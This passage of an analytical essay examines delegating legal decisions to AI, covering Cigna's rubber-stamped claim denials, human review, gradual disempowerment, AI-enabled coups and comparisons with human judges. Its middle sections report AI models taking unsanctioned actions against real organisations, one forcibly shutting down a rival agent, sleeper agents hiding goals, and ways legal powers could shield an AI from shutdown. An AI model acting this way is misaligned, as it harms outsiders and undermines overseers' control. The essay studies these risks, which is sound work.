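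Attempts to help people review AI output have had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI system that was usually right, and concludes that it is hard to give these people useful assistance. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led participants to make fairer decisions in parole cases, where the prisoner, the AI system's recommendation and the system's degree of bias varied. But the experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the system, which is a crude measure because agreeing with correct advice is not a mistake.

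People may defer to advice whether or not they think an AI produced it. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. An AI reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem. The 2026 audit of medical imaging agents found that how far the agents deferred to false findings depended on where the findings appeared to come from.

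### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Automation bias can lead people to review decisions badly even when they try. An organisation can also arrange the work so that reviewers hardly review anything. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had done this with a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

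Company records showed that over two months in 2022 doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

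The savings depended on doctors not reading the files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so a genuine review would have cost more than paying for the test. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals unchallenged.

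Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system, PXDX, existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews came after treatment, no patient lost care. In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company also said that PXDX is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". PXDX was much simpler than current AI, but the doctors' role would raise the same concern if a language model had chosen the claims.

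Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that it had wrongfully delegated its duty to evaluate claims to PXDX (*AI lawsuits spread to health*, Axios, 2023). The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) adds that Cigna's policies had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, Cigna said, had never gone through PXDX, Courthouse News reported.

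The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* reports that several state legislatures were considering bills on insurers' use of AI. It also cites a US Senate committee's finding that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. But many states already required a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds, and Cigna's refusals carried a doctor's signature, so a new law that only required a signature would change very little.

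### The human who takes the blame

A signature can make things worse by making an automatic refusal look like a medical judgment. Green (2021) makes this argument about governments after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He finds that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies still make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability by pointing to the human in charge.

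Green would require agencies to show, before they use a system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. This would be slow, and excessive for software that sorts mail. For decisions about benefits or liberty, it would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas people in Arkansas had to prove the system's faults in court after losing their care.

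*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human with little control over such a system can take the blame for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of the ethnographers' organisation EPIC. Matthias worries instead that nobody will be responsible. Both problems can arise in one accident if an organisation disciplines a powerless operator because it can't identify anyone who had control.

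Utah's promise not to discipline the doctor named on a prescription they never read protects that doctor from blame for a decision they didn't control. A better rule would assign blame according to how much power each party had over the decision. A reviewer who had an hour and the full file should answer for a careless approval, but if the employer allowed only two seconds, the employer should answer for it. In the Cigna case, news reports named individual doctors, but the patients sued the company that designed the process.

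### When review changes the outcome

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, was one of the patients whose claims Dopke refused. Cigna would not pay $350 for a blood test that had detected his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. He then requested an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor who did not work for Cigna read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

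The external doctor had the information, authority and time that Artzt and deVadoss say meaningful oversight needs. The doctor also had no employer who would have preferred a different answer. Review is much less likely to change anything if any of these conditions is missing.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI tool read the hearing transcript and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would check. The state hoped to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. The transcript of a one-hour hearing would run to about 9,000 words and take more than half an hour to read, so a referee who kept to five minutes could check the recommendation against only a small part of it.

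Matthias anticipated this difficulty in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. He overstates the point, because checking is sometimes much quicker than deciding. An official can confirm a date of birth in seconds, but judging whether a witness told the truth takes a reviewer about as long as it took the original decision-maker. Those are the cases where an employer has the most to gain from a reviewer who skims.

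A reviewer needs to see the original evidence as well as the system's account of it. The reviewer also needs to understand the system well enough to question it, and the officials in Arkansas did not. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system, which Australia's aged care assessors lacked.

A review process can subtly penalize disagreement. A Nevada referee who accepted the tool's recommendation would only have to sign it. One who disagreed would have to rewrite the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Such investigations may expose faults in the tool, but if only disagreement leads to extra work and scrutiny, referees will learn to agree. The department could remove much of that pressure by investigating a random sample of agreements too. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, which measured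 their speed and was unlikely to encourage them to open a file.

Reviewers can't approve every step when an AI agent takes hundreds of actions an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. It notes that these arrangements assume a system that hands its output to a human. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work when AI agents act very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions. Artzt and deVadoss's proposal to require review at clear thresholds is more realistic for such systems. For example, Northgate's agent could accept tenants by itself but need a person's approval to reject one.

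An organisation can test how effective its reviewers are by adding cases with known errors to their normal workload, as in the radiologists' experiment, and counting how many they catch. It can correct the missed errors before they take effect. It should also count how many correct decisions the reviewers overturn. A low catch rate in the first month would be a reason to give reviewers more time or automate less, before errors affect anyone's benefits or medicine.

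## Why legal power in AI hands could be hard to take back

Another group of arguments for restricting delegation concerns whether people would keep the authority to correct wrong decisions once AI systems held many legal powers. Without that authority, a reviewer could catch a mistake but no human could correct it. On this view, people could lose control of their institutions even if the systems decided most individual cases well.

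### What each legal power adds

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents may come to play. They are "de facto subjects" of law when their conduct complies with or breaks the law, although they have no legal duties of their own. They are "consumers" of law when they use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and "producers and enforcers" when they write, interpret or apply it. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive and economically valuable work, but Kolt finds early signs of all three roles today.

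Property matters because an AI system without it runs on an account that somebody else pays for and can close. A system that controls money can pay for its own computing. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the system can rent 38 of them for a year with $1 million, and use any profit to rent more. It can also hire people for tasks that need a body or a signature. Kolt points to platforms such as Rent-A-Human, where AI agents can already do this.

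Contracts give other people a reason to keep an AI system running. Suppose an AI agent runs a company with three-year contracts to manage drug stocks for 40 hospitals. Switching the agent off could put the company in breach of every contract and leave the hospitals short of medicines. The hospitals might then oppose a shutdown, whatever they thought of AI.

The power to sue can delay the shutdown of an AI agent. If a regulator ordered a company to stop using the agent, the company could ask a court to suspend the order while it argued its case. An AI agent has no standing (the right to bring a case), so a company or a hired human would have to sue for it. Delaware's draft bill would limit such suits by allowing only the owner of an AI-run company to sue to enforce the company's rights.

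Whoever holds a vote or an office can help change the rules that govern all the other powers. Kolt imagines an AI agent drafting lenient cryptocurrency regulations that make it easier for AI agents to trade online. In a mild version of this that has already happened, Claude models helped write rules for themselves. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, the document that guides the model's behaviour, lists several Claude models among its authors, and they often supplied the first draft. They took no power from anyone, because Anthropic invited them to contribute.

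These powers are worth more together, since money pays for lawyers and courts protect money. AI systems had only fragments of them in late 2026:

| Power | Position in late 2026 | What a loss of control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Humans and companies own whatever AI agents manage | Systems control assets that the owners can't easily withdraw |
| Contracts | AI agents make contracts that bind the people or companies using them | Many people depend on work that only the systems can do |
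| Lawsuits | AI systems cannot sue in their own names | Systems control companies or people that sue for them |
| Votes and offices | SKAI casts votes that may have no legal effect, and Diella has a title but almost certainly hasn't decided a tender | Systems write important rules or cast deciding votes |

### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

An agency can usually stop using an AI system easily in the first month, while the staff who did the work are still there. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide ten benefit claims a day. The agency brings in an AI system and keeps only 100 of the officials. Five years later, the agency discovers that the system gets 5% of claims wrong, which is 500 a day. If it switches the system off, the remaining officials can decide only 1,000 claims a day, and 9,000 people a day will get no decision. A responsible minister might well leave the faulty system running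 while the agency trained new staff.

Training people to take the work back would take longer if nobody had learned it in the meantime. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect skills to decline even before machines take over, because companies and workers have less reason to invest in abilities they think AI will soon replace. They infer this from incentives and do not measure any loss of skill. They also expect competition to discourage companies from withdrawing AI, since a company that returned decisions to slower, more expensive humans could lose customers to one that didn't.

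Legal form also affects how easily a legislature can change its mind. The law creates companies and can dissolve them, but Alexander and colleagues note that natural persons have basic rights such as the right to life. If a country recognised an AI system as a natural person, switching it off might count as killing it. A legislature that wanted to be able to change its mind would therefore have good reason to choose a legal form closer to a company.

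Experience so far is less alarming. Australia ended Robodebt's income averaging with one instruction once the government stopped defending it. In Kazakhstan, Samruk-Kazyna kept SKAI on its board after the financial regulator objected. In both cases, people kept the system because they had money or a reputation at stake, and the software did not act to prevent its removal.

### Misaligned systems with lawful powers

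A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. To gain lasting control, it would have to keep such an aim from one task to the next, hide it during testing, and be capable enough to act on it before anyone intervened. Legal powers would help with the last step, because a bank or supplier has no reason to stop a lawful payment that looks ordinary.

Models have already gone beyond what people authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment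 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while its operators believe they have contained it. None of the models was using a legal power, however, and the incidents do not by themselves show that any model had a hidden aim lasting beyond one task.

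Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for the new rating partly on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. If it had, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore relies much more on such misalignment being absent than on the company being able to contain it.

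METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version.

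The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. This makes the criticism more credible, since the company had an interest in a favourable verdict.

METR's reason for calling the risk low matters more than the rating to anyone deciding whether to give an AI system legal powers. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A legal power may also outlast the model it was first given to. If a statute lets "a computer" decide, an agency can replace the computer's software with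 a far more capable model without asking the legislature again.

This argument assumes that an AI system could have a lasting, hidden aim, which is doubtful. Sceptics can accept every incident above and still say that models make local mistakes, which testing and monitoring can reduce. They can also argue that legal powers are poorly suited to a secret plan, because lawsuits are slow and public and large purchases leave records. That is a good reason to expect early warnings, but they will help only if somebody reads the records and can still act on them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that even a leading developer may find this difficult.

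### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system has a hidden aim. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people, so they must keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do most of this work, economies and governments will need people less. People will then also be less able to steer them, because people with less money and no power to strike have less influence.

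Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending. It loses money if its schools are bad or its people are too sick to work. Twenty years later, most of the revenue comes from a few highly automated companies. The government can now neglect the schools without losing much revenue, but losing one of those companies would devastate its budget. No official decided to stop serving the public, and each step, such as automating the tax office, may have saved money and reduced errors.

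Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the argument, but Norway shows the argument's limits. The country earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it already was one when it found the oil. Strong institutions can evidently outlast a government's financial need for its people, at least for some decades.

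Governments can restrain companies, and voters can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, since companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the state instead of on employers, while the state will no longer depend on its people.

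Law would be part of the same process. Human officials apply rules with some discretion and can refuse orders. Kolt expects AI agents to take over more of this work and lists ways the result could stop functioning as law for humans. New rules might appear faster than people could learn them, or rest on reasoning that no human could follow. AI agents might also detect and punish almost every breach, which would end civil disobedience and could penalise people before they could challenge an unjust law in court. Since only a few companies make the leading models, the agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it might share biases.

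Most of this is a forecast, and developments so far have been modest. In 2023 a Brazilian city adopted a ChatGPT-written ordinance about water meters, but human legislators still had to pass it. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws.

The argument depends heavily on people failing to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that speeds up the process but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and changing views of AI. Their scenario also extends current trends, although many past trends have reversed. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

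Jedlička overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to restrain AI and explain why they might fail. But the broader point is sound, and recent events support it. Australia's Senate voted to restore human judgment in aged care assessments after complaints about the software. Utah's medical board gained a role in supervising AI prescribing after demanding that the trial stop.

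Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to such examples. Australia still needs assessors, Utah still needs doctors, and both governments need people's votes and taxes. Successful resistance in these cases suggests acting while governments still need people, but it cannot show that resistance would work once governments needed them much less.

Among other measures, the paper considers requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. According to the paper, such limits would mostly be "stopgaps". The more money a restriction costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. These problems give countries a reason to coordinate, but they are a weak argument for doing nothing, since a stopgap that preserves human skills for ten years also leaves people able to choose something better.

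### Rulers who no longer need officials

A small group of humans could also use AI systems to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators need people such as soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse or warn the public. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would remove this obstacle.

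Suppose an unlawful order to postpone an election must pass through 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is only about 12%. If obedient software replaces 18 of them, the chance that the order gets through rises to 81%. Real officials influence one another, so their choices are not independent, but a few reluctant people can still stop a plan that most of their colleagues would accept.

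Davidson and colleagues identify two further dangers. A company's leaders could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to models they help build. Researchers have already made experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. Neither danger requires misalignment, because a system that perfectly follows one ambitious person's wishes may be more useful for a coup than one that sometimes disobeys.

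Formal legal authority would make the first danger worse. If a statute lets a computer under a minister's control issue arrest warrants, the minister doesn't need to persuade a judge or dismiss one who refuses.

The weakest assumption is about what AI can do. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which it acknowledges is far beyond the AI of April 2025, when it was published. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no government is known to have an army that can operate without human soldiers. The paper also makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

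DOGE's use of ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants for cancellation is a small precedent for the point about officials. It may have let DOGE avoid needing a large staff, some of whom could have objected. But a court ruled against the cancellations, which shows that removing officials from one stage isn't enough while independent courts remain.

Defenders of automation can also argue that software might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, because an official may give in to threats against their family and an AI system has no family to threaten. This is true only if the system's rules put the law above the leader's instructions and the leader cannot change those rules. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to test for secret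 loyalties and to secure their systems against their own senior executives. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but doing so would alert others while they could still object.

### Giving AI systems rights to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also helped to design the A-corp, would instead give AI systems limited rights to make contracts, own property and sue. In Kolt's summary of their case, such rights would encourage productive economic activity and trade that benefits both sides, and would make humans safer.

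A simple game with invented numbers shows how rights could make conflict less likely. Suppose humans and a capable AI system each get 5 if they leave each other alone. If one side strikes first, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 2. Each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, because 6 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0. Both sides therefore strike and get 2 each.

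Now suppose the AI system can own what it earns and enforce its contracts, and that trade raises the value of peace by 3, to 8, for each side. Striking still brings only 6, so neither side has a reason to strike if it expects the other to hold back. An AI system with no rights has less to lose by striking, since humans can take whatever it produces and switch it off.

The result depends on the payoffs. If the AI system becomes so powerful that a successful attack would bring it 10, trade worth 8 no longer deters it. Trade also has to remain worthwhile for both sides. Even a much more productive partner may gain from trading with a weaker one, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so people could struggle to afford basic goods even if nobody broke a contract. In the game, even when both sides benefit from trade, they are safe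 only as long as they trust each other, because a side that expects an attack still does better by striking.

Kolt warns that granting these rights "could backfire", because AI agents with full legal standing could help shape the law towards goals hostile to human interests. Since the law recognised companies as persons, they have similarly used their wealth to influence the rules that govern them. Salib and Goldstein consider some of the risks of their own proposal.

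The proposal also conflicts with the wish to keep delegation reversible. If a legislature can cancel an AI system's property rights at will, the system has little reason to rely on them, so the rights will do little to prevent conflict. If the legislature makes the rights secure, it can't easily withdraw them if the system turns out to be dangerous. A small, fixed budget that the system could spend within set limits would reduce the damage from a mistake, but it would give the system less to lose by starting a conflict.

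## Whether human delegation is any better

Most of the dangers of delegating to AI systems also arise when people delegate to other people. Ministers sign what their clerks draft, trustees hand investments to firms they rarely check, and courts give guardians control over strangers' lives. People even delegate to fixed rules, such as a speed limit that applies whether or not the road is empty. If oversight of these arrangements is often poor, it seems unfair to reject an AI system for falling short of an ideal that no human official has met.

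In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) apply this argument to government. They think governments already run on algorithms in officials' brains and in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. Officials forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices, while groups fall into groupthink or leave the work to somebody else. In a report for ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, Coglianese adds that people can be too easily persuaded. Coglianese and Lai want officials to check, case by case, whether a task suits machine learning and whether a system would demonstrably improve on what happens now, rather than automate everything.

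Some opposition to machines may also have little to do with how well they perform. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes people who prefer human forecasters even though algorithms generally forecast more accurately, and others who prefer humans without clear evidence either way.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case for machines the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic when the decisions are about people. Showing that humans decide badly does not prove that a machine would do better, but it does change what a critic of AI has to show. The evidence suggests that humans decide worse than many people would expect.

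### The judge an applicant happens to get

People who seek asylum in the United States may have to persuade an immigration judge that they would face persecution at home. A clerk assigns the case to a judge at random. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined how much this assignment matters. Their data included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a judge.

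Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. If both judges had decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83. In one regional office, some asylum officers accepted no Chinese applicants and others accepted as many as 68%. The chance of success also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

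The gaps between judges have not closed. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a research project that publishes court data, found that over about six years one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. Some of this difference may arise because judges hear different mixes of nationalities and different shares of applicants with lawyers. *Refugee Roulette* partly avoids this problem by comparing how judges in the same court decided cases from the same country. Neither source can show which judge was right, but the two Miami judges can't both have been applying the law correctly to similar people.

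Other research suggests that irrelevant events affect judges' decisions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that judges grant parole less often as a session goes on and more often after a meal, though other researchers think that study overlooked factors in how the cases were arranged.

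Human guardians can abuse their power, which is far worse than deciding inconsistently. Courts in Clark County, Nevada, appointed April Parks as guardian of many elderly people, which gave her control over their money and where they lived. She exploited and stole from them, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. The courts that appointed her were also supposed to supervise her. Her wards would have been much better off with a guardian who simply did whatever ChatGPT suggested.

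### Predicting who will miss court

A comparison is fair only if the human and the machine do the same task. On bail, Caputo cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which used records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants. Judges there had to decide whom to release before trial, mainly by predicting who would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to make the same prediction.

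"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compares judges' bail decisions with those an algorithm would have made. Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court, so the study estimated this from similar defendants who had been released. It checked the result by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who heard similar cases. In the study's simulation, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

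This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. It was a simulation of one prediction, and a judge may have good reasons to release someone who is fairly likely to miss a hearing, such as a child at home. Bail also suits machine learning unusually well because courts record whether each released defendant returned, whereas governments rarely learn what happened to the asylum seekers they sent back. An algorithm trained on past asylum decisions would learn to imitate the judges who made them, including those studied in *Refugee Roulette*.

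### Is a stricter judge a better judge?

Language models can attempt decisions that have no such record of outcomes. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal, based on a real war crimes case, that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent.

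The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. GPT-4o responded more to precedent, as had law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy, but it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated a second experiment, this time using GPT-5 and comparing it with 61 federal judges. The question was which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, it applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which here meant the state where both parties lived.

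According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

Posner and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a human can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result, so they don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

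This defence fits the first experiment better than the second. A judge who responds to sympathy may be showing mercy, though the same habit would hurt a defendant who was merely unlikeable. In the car accident case, sympathy for a party had no significant effect on the judges either, so mercy does not explain their departures from the law. They may have preferred the state law that gave the better result. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the design can't settle this, because the form of each state's law varied together with its content. The 61 judges were also split across eight versions of the case, about eight per version. In a real court, they would probably have asked a law clerk to research such a technical point.

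Whether strict application is desirable depends on why the law delegated the power. Someone claiming a benefit with a fixed formula wants the formula followed, and a strict reader of Australia's social security law would have refused to raise Robodebt's averaged debts. But a trustee is given the power to decide which child needs money most because no formula would do. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, Posner and Saran (2025) added their own comment that they doubt there are many cases in which strict application is desirable and emotion would get in the way. That may be true of appeals before federal judges, but it is much less plausible for the millions of routine decisions that benefit agencies make.

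Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. But in the same lecture he described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them, so the objection applies to them too. For close cases, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," a preference that has more to do with public debate than accuracy.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

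A strict judge should give the same answer to the same question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that slight changes in a question's format could lead the models tested to wildly different conclusions about what a legal text means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) disagrees with lawyers who already consider such models "good enough" to help judges interpret texts.

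*Generative Gap Filling* is more favourable to the models. It reanalyses results from Jonathan Choi, a law professor who had GPT-4.1 decide five contested legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times. The verdict changed in no more than 3% of rewordings on two questions and in 2–9% on a third. On the other two, the verdicts split almost evenly. The models were about as far from average human opinion as individual people are. A typical person's answer was 21–23 percentage points from the human average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

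So the models were unstable mainly on questions that also divide people. An important difference is that interested parties could exploit the models' instability, as Purushothama and colleagues warn. A company with a case before an AI judge could privately test 2,000 versions of its argument on the same model and file the one that wins most often, which it couldn't do with a human judge.

### Removal, punishment and motive

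Human delegates can be dismissed, and critics often assume this makes them easier to control. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counted 279 immigration judges who had been fired or had resigned since October 2024, about 38% of those employed just before then. By June 2026, judges were denying 94% of asylum cases.

Judges who kept their jobs became stricter too. Of the 130 who decided cases from 2021 through 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. Fear of dismissal can't explain all of this, because denials had already been rising under President Biden and the mix of cases may have changed. But a government that can remove bad judges can also remove judges who rule against it. Officials who might refuse an unlawful order do provide protection, though less if the government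 can replace them quickly.

A government that runs its own AI system can change the system's decisions by rewriting its instructions, without dismissing anyone. This might take an afternoon, and the public would find out only if a law required disclosure. By comparison, replacing 279 judges took almost two years and was visible enough for outsiders to count them.

A clearer advantage of human delegates is that they can be punished. The prospect of 16 years in prison presumably deters some guardians from doing what Parks did. It can't deter an AI system, and punishing the people behind the system is fair only if they had enough control over it to deserve punishment.

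AI compares more favourably on motive. Parks wanted money, and so do officials who take bribes. An AI system has no such motive, although its supplier may. But courts and legislatures have had centuries to learn what tempts people, so guardians must file accounts, trustees generally may not buy the trust's property for themselves, and judges must withdraw from their relatives' cases. These rules would do little to catch an AI system's errors when nobody profits from them.

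### A thousand separate mistakes or one shared mistake

The comparison with human delegates is weakest on scale. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit in each of two countries. In the first, a different official decides each application, and each official independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. In the second, one AI system decides them all, with a 99% chance of getting every application right and a 1% chance that a flaw makes it get every one wrong.

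The expected number of errors is the same. For the officials it is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and for the system it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Everything else is different:

| | 1,000 independent officials | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no errors | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 25 errors | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Chance that every decision is wrong | Effectively zero | 1% |

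Most of the time the AI system's country does better. But suppose each country has a tribunal that can hear 50 appeals a month. The officials' ten or so victims would all get a hearing within a month. If the system failed, the last of its 1,000 victims would wait 20 months, by which time some would have lost their homes. So 1,000 errors in one year do much more harm than the same number spread over 100 years. If the country installs a new version every year and each has the same 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is about 18%.

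One advantage of shared errors is that somebody may notice them. If the second country checked the first 100 decisions before issuing the rest, and stopped as soon as it found the flaw, a failure would affect only 100 people. The expected number of errors would fall from ten to one, far fewer than the officials make. Human mistakes are scattered, so finding one does little to help locate the others. The AI system is therefore the better choice if someone checks it early and can recognise the flaw, but it is dangerous if nobody does.

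Real officials aren't independent either. If all 1,000 follow the same mistaken memo, they will produce the same disaster as the software. The immigration judges became stricter together without sharing a program. In practice, human error lies between the two columns. Officials' decisions still usually vary somewhat, since one official may misread the memo and another may object to it.

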